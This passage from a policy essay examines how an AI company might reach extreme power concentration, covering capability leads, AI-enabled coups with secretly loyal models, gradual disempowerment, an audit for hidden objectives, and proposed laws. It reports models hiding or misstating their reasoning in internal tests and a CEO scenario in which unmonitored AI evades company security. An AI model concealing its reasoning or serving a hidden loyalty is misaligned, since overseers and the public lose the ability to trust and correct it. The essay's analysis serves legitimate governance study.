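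A company's lead over other AI companies is probably smaller than the gap between its private and public models, because rivals can have strong private models too. Anthropic and OpenAI evidently both do. Nobody outside the companies can easily compare these private models.

A company might also struggle to use such a model for a secret plan. Mills reports that the strongest models have been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and that some have hidden their reasoning or given a false account of it. Executives who wanted to use such a model to seize power would have to trust it not to deceive them too.

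### How a short lead could grow

The case for a decisive lead is much stronger if AI takes over most AI research. Cotra argues that progress would then become so fast that a lead of a few months would cover far more of it. In simplified form:

lead in capability = lead in time × speed of progress

Suppose one company is three months ahead of its rival when its AI makes its research ten times faster. In the three months the rival needs to reach the same point, the leader makes as much progress as it would previously have made in 30 months. The rival's research then speeds up too, but if both companies now move at the same speed, the leader keeps that 30-month lead, measured at the old pace.

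Epoch AI's prices give a rough idea of how much this would matter. In the full report on them, *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman (2026) estimates that the cost of a given level of performance falls by about 47% a quarter. A three-month lead therefore normally cuts costs by a factor of about two, while thirty months of progress would cut them by a factor of about 600. The true factor would probably be smaller, because cheaper chips presumably account for some of the past savings, and AI research alone can't make new chips appear ten times faster.

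The tenfold speed-up is only an assumption. According to OpenAI figures that Liberty quotes, by mid-August 2026 the company's research staff were using 3.1 days of AI agents' work for each day of human work, and the typical researcher used more than $600 worth of computing a day. Liberty rightly warns that this doesn't mean research was going 3.1 times as fast, because the work agents can't do becomes the bottleneck.

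Rivals also have ways to keep up. Researchers change jobs, and AI techniques spread much faster than the know-how for making advanced chips. A rival can also buy access to the leader's released models and use them for its own research. Meta reportedly spends billions of dollars a year on Claude. But these methods help less if the leader stops releasing its best models, and a tenfold speed-up would leave rivals very little time to respond.

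One of Cotra's two proposed rules would forbid a leading company from keeping its best AI to itself. She thinks a company that did so might rapidly develop weapons that could threaten the American military. It would still have to build and test them, which takes materials, factories and land, and these are harder to hide than a computer program.

Forecasting is probably one of the abilities that would gain least from a 30-month lead. The best AI systems are already about level with the best human forecasters, and much of the remaining error comes from luck or from events that leave no trace in the data. A better model can find more software flaws, however, because the evidence is already in the code. A company with a very large lead would therefore be more dangerous as a hacker or weapons designer than as an economic forecaster.

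### How an advantage could become control

A coup normally needs the cooperation of many people. Soldiers can refuse to fire, officials can ignore orders and workers can strike. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, argue that advanced AI could remove this protection, and they identify three risk factors:

- **AI loyal to institutional leaders.** A head of government or a general could replace soldiers and officials with AI that obeys that one person. The leader would no longer need to win people over.
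- **Secret loyalties.** People who run an AI project could train its models to serve them while appearing to serve everyone. Military robots could pass their security tests and take part in a coup years later.
- **Exclusive access.** A few people in a company or government could be the only ones able to use AI with superhuman abilities in weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and hacking.

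Loyal AI workers would mostly help people who already hold public office, but a company could use the other two. Kastner (2025), in *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, imagines a chief executive who uses unmonitored AI assistants to get around the company's own security and plant a hidden loyalty in its models. Each generation of models passes the loyalty to the next. Once the models are in wide use, they help the executive manipulate public debate and persuade the government to force rival companies to merge.

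Davidson and colleagues treat forecasting mainly as part of strategic planning. People preparing a coup would want to know which commanders would resist, how fast a court could act and when the public would notice. Good answers could help them choose when to act and avoid arrest. But these questions are about a few hundred people, whose private messages would help more than the payment records of the whole population.

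Most of the danger in this account comes from the AI's obedience and its ability to use force. A leader with a secretly loyal robot army would not need good inflation forecasts, and a company with excellent forecasts would still have to obey the police if it had no way to use force. Better planning makes each of the three risk factors more dangerous, but none of them requires the exclusive data that Stanger worried about.

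The coups report is mostly about how someone might seize one country, which by itself falls short of extreme power concentration. Davidson and colleagues suggest that a person who wanted to rule the world might do best to seize the United States first, or whichever country led in superhuman AI, and expand from there. Expanding would be another difficult step, because other countries, some with nuclear weapons, would have a strong reason to resist.

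### Losing control without a coup

Power could also shift slowly, without anyone planning it or even breaking the law. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and states serve people's interests partly because they can't function without people. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does most of this work better and more cheaply, people lose the influence that came from being needed.

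Kulveit and colleagues expect the economic and political effects to reinforce each other. Companies that profit from replacing workers would spend some of the money on influencing laws and public opinion. Friendlier laws would then let them replace more workers and have more money to spend. They also point out that a government that relied on taxing AI profits would have less reason to care what citizens wanted. The American federal government now gets more than four-fifths of its revenue from individual income and payroll taxes.

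Countries that live off oil are a rough test of the last point. Many are undemocratic, which fits the theory. But Norway already had strong democratic institutions when it found oil, and it has kept them. That suggests a democracy can survive such a change if its institutions are already strong, though Norway still depends on its people for nearly everything except the oil money.

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote the coups report, describes what this might look like. Elections continue, and the candidate who promises the biggest handouts wins. Most people accept the arrangement because they are getting richer. A few oligarchs decide on foreign policy and investment, and shape what everyone else reads and believes.

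Companies already show small signs of turning money into political influence. *Democrats Are Playing With the AI Fire* (Gallagher, 2026) reports that the crypto and AI industries together put more than $520 million into winning allies in both parties before the 2026 midterm elections. Voters still rejected some of the candidates the AI industry backed. Page describes a more hopeful possibility, in which cheap AI helps ordinary people check politicians' claims and hold them to their promises. That could make money less effective in politics.

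This slow loss of human influence could happen even with dozens of firms competing fiercely. Competition would make it worse if, as Kulveit and colleagues expect, firms that keep using people lose out to firms that don't. Although competition between AI companies is good protection against one of them taking over, it does little to stop people in general from losing influence.

A single company would also need a long time to dominate the world economy through ordinary growth. Suppose a company produces 0.5% of world output and grows by 30% a year, while the rest of the world grows by 3%. The company would need about 23 years to produce as much as everyone else combined, and about eight even if it doubled its output every year. Governments would have time to notice, though by then they might depend too much on the company's taxes and services to act.

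### The government in the way

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), published by Forethought in November, is one of the few attempts to put numbers on these dangers. It estimates a chance of about 23% that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. The routes that involve only the leader of an AI company add up to about 8%. More than half of the 23% comes from routes in which a head of government takes part. The two most likely of these are an autocracy getting ahead of the democracies in AI and the leader of a democracy joining forces with a top AI company.

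Both figures assume that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, arrives this century and reliably does what the people in control of it intend. Suppose someone thinks there is a 70% chance that superintelligence arrives in time, and a 50% chance that it is reliable if it does. The 8% would then contribute:

0.7 × 0.5 × 8% = 2.8%

The 70% and 50% are only illustrative. The 8% also covers every way a company's leader might succeed alone, so a takeover based on exclusive data and economic forecasts could account for only part of it.

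The estimates are very uncertain because nonplus combined gut feelings with a simple model whose inputs were also gut feelings. The estimates are useful mainly for showing which routes a researcher who has studied the subject finds more likely, and why.

The figure for a company is low mainly because the government of the company's own country would probably notice its growing power and could step in. A government has police, courts and an army, and a company's datacentres and executives are usually within their reach. The Department of War did Anthropic a lot of damage in their dispute, even though the department depended on Claude.

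This argument is weaker if the company's preparations are invisible. A government can't see a hidden loyalty in a model it has bought the way it can see a new datacentre. It may also hesitate to act against its only supplier of cyber defence. And if AI research became ten times faster, a law that took parliament six months to pass would be out of date by what is now five years of research.

The government's powers do little to restrain the company if the head of government is its ally. The company would supply the AI, and the head of government would supply legal authority, soldiers and protection from prosecution. Critics of the AI industry have long worried about a milder version of this, in which a handful of companies develop the most powerful AI in close partnership with governments. In 2023 the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio called control by a few companies the "number two problem" after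 AI's threat to human survival, according to Fortune (2026).

A government can easily change AI suppliers, as events in early 2026 showed. Hours after the Department of War moved against Anthropic, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for its classified networks (Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, 2026). OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's safety concerns, but critics objected that its agreement left a lot of room for military uses, including surveillance of Americans. Competition between suppliers made it harder for any one company to dictate to the government, and easier for the government to find a company that would agree to its terms.

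DOGE is more like an alliance between a company's owner and a president than a company acting alone, because Musk got access to government records with the president's help rather than by outwitting anyone. Their public quarrel a few months later shows that such an alliance can be short-lived. It might last longer if AI had already replaced the officials and soldiers who could take sides when the partners fell out.

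Some people expect governments to go further and nationalise the companies, partly or fully. Linch, commenting on Cotra's essay, thought this much more likely than a company overpowering the state. The executive branch might then decide whom frontier models obey and who can use them. That would end the danger from the company, but it could give a president the loyal AI workforce described in the coups report.

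### When concentration becomes catastrophe

Many experts already rate the concentration of power among the worst risks from AI. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 to judge 24 risks over the next five years. The survey had three rounds and used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers.

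The experts rated power centralisation among the five most severe risks if governments and companies carried on as usual. It was also one of only five risks they gave more than a 10% chance of causing catastrophe even if governments and companies took practical steps to reduce it.

These results support the argument less strongly than they appear to. The study counted an outcome as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion or did intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as a worldwide collapse of democracy. $100 billion is less than 0.1% of annual world output. So an expert could expect a catastrophe without expecting anyone to gain permanent control.

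The category was also broad. In the catalogue of risks the study used, power centralisation includes the unfair distribution of AI's benefits, and the power need not belong to one company. Saeri and colleagues describe the percentages as a summary of expert belief and warn that small changes to the thresholds could move a risk above or below 10%.

Extreme power concentration requires much more than great wealth and political influence. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* uses the term only for power that becomes entrenched and reinforces itself, so even the richest company in history could have great influence over a government without qualifying.

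Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that each step from a harmful event to a permanent one needs its own evidence. They say that showing people depend on AI doesn't show they have lost control for good, since people may still be able to make the important decisions, replace the system or change the institutions that rely on it. The loss would be permanent only if people had no realistic way to regain control.

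This is a strong objection to Stanger's argument, which moves quickly from valuable data to unaccountable power. A city that relies on one company's software can usually switch to another supplier, even if switching is slow and expensive. In Cotra's scenario the city can't switch, because no other AI is good enough to protect it from the company's AI. So a very large capability lead could make dependence permanent, while a large private dataset probably couldn't.

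The objection is less convincing as a reason to wait. If power becomes entrenched gradually, nobody may be able to prove that it is permanent until people have tried to take it back and failed. Power can also do terrible harm without being permanent. The British Crown eventually took India from the East India Company, but only after about a century of company rule that included the Bengal famine of 1770, which may have killed millions.

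## What could prevent or expose such a concentration?

Making any one of the five premises false would close this route to power. Controls on data would make premise 1, that one company gets records others lack, less likely to hold. Rules for frontier models would mainly shorten the capability lead that lasting control depends on. Rules on trading, politics and mergers would make it harder to turn forecasts into power. By December 2026 lawmakers were paying a lot of attention to dangerous models but very little to exclusive data or forecasting.

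### Keeping government records out of company models

An agency can use a company's AI on its own records without handing them over if it runs the model on its own servers and its contract forbids the supplier to copy the data or train on it. In April 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to bar suppliers from training "publicly or commercially available" AI on nonpublic government data without the agency's explicit consent. The literal wording doesn't cover a model the supplier keeps to itself, which is the kind a company would want for secret forecasting.

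Agencies would have to enforce these contracts and pay for the separate servers. The bigger problem is that these contracts would restrain only the contractors. DOGE got its access because the president ordered agencies to open their records, and the officials who might have refused worked for him.

Access logs would make copying easier to detect. Each database would record who searched or exported what, and send the log to an organization outside the agency, such as GAO. Storing logs is cheap, but checking them takes skilled staff. Agencies could also add a different handful of invented people to each user's copy of the data, as mapmakers have added invented streets. If one of those people turned up in a company's files, investigators would know whose copy had leaked. This method would probably fail if the company kept only statistics or a trained model.

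Lawmakers could also make companies disclose what they train on. The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, a bill from March 2026, would set disclosure rules for how developers build and train general-purpose models, according to *Jacobs, Beyer, Lawler Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Promote AI Foundation Model Transparency* (2026), from Sara Jacobs's office. A company that had trained on leaked tax records would be unlikely to list them, but a whistleblower would then have a specific false statement to contradict.

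### Sharing data, or bargaining over it

Governments could make their records less exclusive by letting more approved researchers analyse them, as Denmark and the Netherlands do. The United States allows this for some census and survey data at secure research centres. Statistical agencies would have to vet each project and check that the results don't identify anyone, and wider access would increase the risk of a leak.

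Opening the data to everybody could increase the concentration. Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) argue in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* that public information helps people in proportion to their ability to exploit it, which depends on their capital. Suppose a rich company can gain 10 from a dataset and a small rival can gain 1. If the company already has the data, publishing it adds 1 for the rival and nothing for the company. If neither has it, publishing it adds 10 for the company and 1 for the rival. So publication helps most with data that has already leaked to one company, and secure research access is safer for the rest.

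Vincent and colleagues want groups such as journalists, scientists and chatbot users to pool their data and bargain over it, much as a union bargains over wages. A trusted organisation would negotiate enforceable contracts that set payment, limit how a company could use the data, and require it to report what it did. Competition authorities would first have to confirm that the pools aren't illegal cartels, and researchers would need better ways to measure what a dataset adds to a model. AI companies would pay more for data, which small ones might find hardest to afford.

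The proposal would do little about federal records, because people can't withhold their tax returns to get better terms. A pool might also sell exclusive rights to the highest bidder and create the problem it was meant to prevent. As a possible safeguard, Vincent and colleagues suggest licensing some data freely to everyone except the market leaders.

### Cotra's two rules for AI companies

Cotra would require companies to sell any model they use internally. Governments and rivals could then use the same AI to check on the company, and a private lead would last only until the model went on sale. An outside inspector would have to verify which models were running in the company's datacentres.

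Even a 60-day delay for testing before the sale could give a company the equivalent of about 20 months of progress at its old pace, if AI had made its research ten times faster. The company could also set a price nobody could afford. Buyers of the model wouldn't get the private data the company used with it, so the rule would do more to reduce a lead in capability than to reduce the advantage Stanger describes.

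Safety is the most serious objection to requiring a company to sell any model it uses. A company that thought its private model too dangerous to release would have to sell it anyway or stop using it, even for research into making it safer. Davidson and colleagues recommend sharing frontier systems with several stakeholders, which is easier to do safely because Congress, the courts and outside auditors could have access to a model that criminals couldn't buy.

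Cotra would also require companies to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, and to have internal controls that stop a chief executive from secretly training them to do otherwise. A law-abiding model would refuse to hack a government database, no matter who asked. But it could still help with a tax loophole, a bet against a currency or a legal campaign to sway voters. It would also need a rule for whose reading of the law to follow. Cote did not rule until October 2026 on the access that OPM had given DOGE in early 2025, but a model asked to copy the files would have had to comply or refuse at once.

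Neither rule would show a government how quickly a lead was growing. According to George Whitesides's office, the proposed Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, to track how much AI systems research and develop their successors.

### Developers' own rules, and how to check them

Some companies have already published rules of this kind. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic told the model to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even at Anthropic's own request. OpenAI's Model Spec rules out using its models to manipulate people on a large scale or undermine their participation in civic life. The companies give up little by making these commitments, and they enforce the commitments themselves. Anthropic also wrote its constitution for its generally available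 models, and acknowledged that some of its specialised models didn't fully fit it.

Anyone can test whether a public model refuses to help plan a coup, but the result doesn't show how a private model would behave, and a model with a hidden loyalty might refuse everyone except the person it secretly serves. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model with a secret aim and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's parameters and training data succeeded, but the fourth, which could only question the model, failed.

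An audit for secret loyalties probably needs access to the training process as well as the finished model. Companies will object that this exposes trade secrets. An executive with very capable AI might also hide a loyalty much better than researchers have. Davidson and colleagues advise governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that one compromised model doesn't control everything, though this would mean paying for some duplication.

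### Trading, politics and mergers

Disclosure could reveal that an AI company was using its private models to trade or influence elections. Large American investment managers already publish many of their shareholdings every quarter, and securities regulators could demand faster and fuller reports from AI developers. The reports would need to cover all of a developer's trades, because it would be hard to prove which ones a model had suggested. Rivals could copy the disclosed positions. A company would call this unfair, but the copying would also gradually reduce its advantage.

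Disclosure is less useful for exposing political use. After Grok made unprompted remarks about South Africa in May 2025, xAI began publishing the standing instructions it gives the chatbot. Such instructions could reveal an explicit order to favour one candidate, but not a slant added in training. Election regulators or researchers could ask a chatbot the same political questions every week from many accounts, but they might still miss a slant aimed only at certain users.

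Employees may be the most likely people to notice a secret plan. California's AI safety law protects frontier developers' employees who report certain risks or violations, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Americans for Responsible Innovation pointed out in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the version of the federal act introduced in July 2026 gave whistleblowers no way to report violations. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three employees, one of whom believed the reason was "prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI", according to Hashim and Irwin's *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (2026). Whistleblower protection is easy to provide, but it becomes less useful as AI replaces the staff who might have spoken up.

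Courts can use antitrust law to make a company share exclusive data. In September 2025 an American judge ordered Google to share some of its search data with rivals, after finding that it had illegally maintained a monopoly. But the order came almost five years after the Justice Department filed the case. American law also allows a company to become dominant by having a better product, and the company in Stanger's argument need not be a monopolist. Antitrust is probably more useful for blocking mergers between leading AI developers, because regulators can act before the companies combine.

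### Laws, bills and promises in December 2026

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals in Congress, none of which had become law. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced models, let the government block dangerous ones and leave stronger state laws in place. The comparison mentions no limits on exclusive data or on trading with private forecasts.

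The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. Its July version defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, according to the *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office. Developers keep getting the same performance from less computing, so a fixed threshold would miss a growing number of capable models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company could release an advanced model. Both bills rely on independent organisations for testing.

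The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, comes closest to addressing secret use. Government evaluators inside the companies would test models before both internal and external use, and CAISI could limit how fast capabilities grow. Violators would face civil penalties, according to Sara Jacobs's office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Most of the measures would start after 18 months, but the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately.

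Evaluators already inside a company could also measure its forecasting advantage. They could give its private model a few hundred questions about the coming months, let it use the company's own data, and later compare its answers with market prices. This would cost little and directly test Stanger's second and third premises.

California's *SB 53* requires large frontier developers to send the state confidential summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. But the law defines catastrophic risk in terms of mass casualties or $1 billion in property damage, from causes such as weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, so it would not cover a company that quietly modelled voters or traded on its forecasts. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the state has no systematic way to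 check compliance and must depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

The White House relied on companies' promises. At a lunch there on 29 September 2026, the heads of the largest technology companies signed a "morally binding" commitment. It encourages them to use internal controls during training, appoint a team to prevent unintended intrusions and hire an outside auditor. The White House later gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire their auditors. Görgen reports that the auditor's findings go to each company's board, and that no public authority receives them or can impose penalties. A board could therefore learn of a dangerous plan and keep it secret, or even support it.

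The European Union has stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to test general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers must also publish a summary of their training data. But the preamble to the EU's AI Act exempts models that a company uses purely for internal processes, if the models aren't essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. A model used only to trade for its owner might qualify.

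| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Internal use of models | Data or forecasting |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Revised bill | July version covered development as well as release | No limits reported |
| MONITOR Act | New bill | Approval is for release | No limits reported |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Tests before internal use | No limits reported |
| White House commitment | Signed, not legally binding | Controls during training | No limits reported |
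| California's SB 53 | In force | Confidential risk summaries | Neither |
| EU AI Act | Commission can enforce | Exempts some purely internal uses | Public summary of training data |

### Central control or wider access

Safety rules can themselves concentrate power. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski accepts that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons, but warns that restricting access to prevent this lets a few companies decide who may work at the frontier and on what. His example is an Anthropic policy, since reversed, that could secretly worsen Claude's answers when a user seemed to be training a rival model. He objects that Anthropic "assumed the decision was theirs to make".

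Moving the decision to a government creates a similar risk. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary would have appointed the official in charge without Senate confirmation, according to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a LessWrong post. Such an official could approve an allied company's models and hold back its rivals', making it easier for a president and an AI company to join forces.

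Private assessors would spread the power more widely, but someone would have to build that industry from scratch. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that with only about five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent. But the government would need enough staff to keep up with every release. An earlier draft of the FRONTIER Act authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, according to the *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* from Lori Trahan's office. That is much less than the billions that Konwinski says it costs to train a new frontier model.

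Spreading the technology also has dangers. A developer can't recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, and a model that helps a government find flaws in its software can help a criminal exploit them. Cotra sees a conflict between spreading the technology and safety even among responsible companies, because keeping several of them equally advanced means closer competition and less time to make each model safe.

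Konwinski proposes a research commons, funded by public and charitable money, where scientists could use frontier-scale computing and the best models without joining a private company. He admits that it couldn't match the largest companies' budgets, so it wouldn't close a large capability lead. But it could train people who understand frontier models well enough to audit them and whose jobs don't depend on a developer.

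Governments could also widen access in stages, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, but not let the developer choose the users. A panel answerable to Congress and the courts as well as the president could decide who gets a dangerous model first, and hear appeals from those it turns down. The panel would probably be slower than a company acting alone, so hospitals or power companies could have to wait for a model they needed to repair their software.
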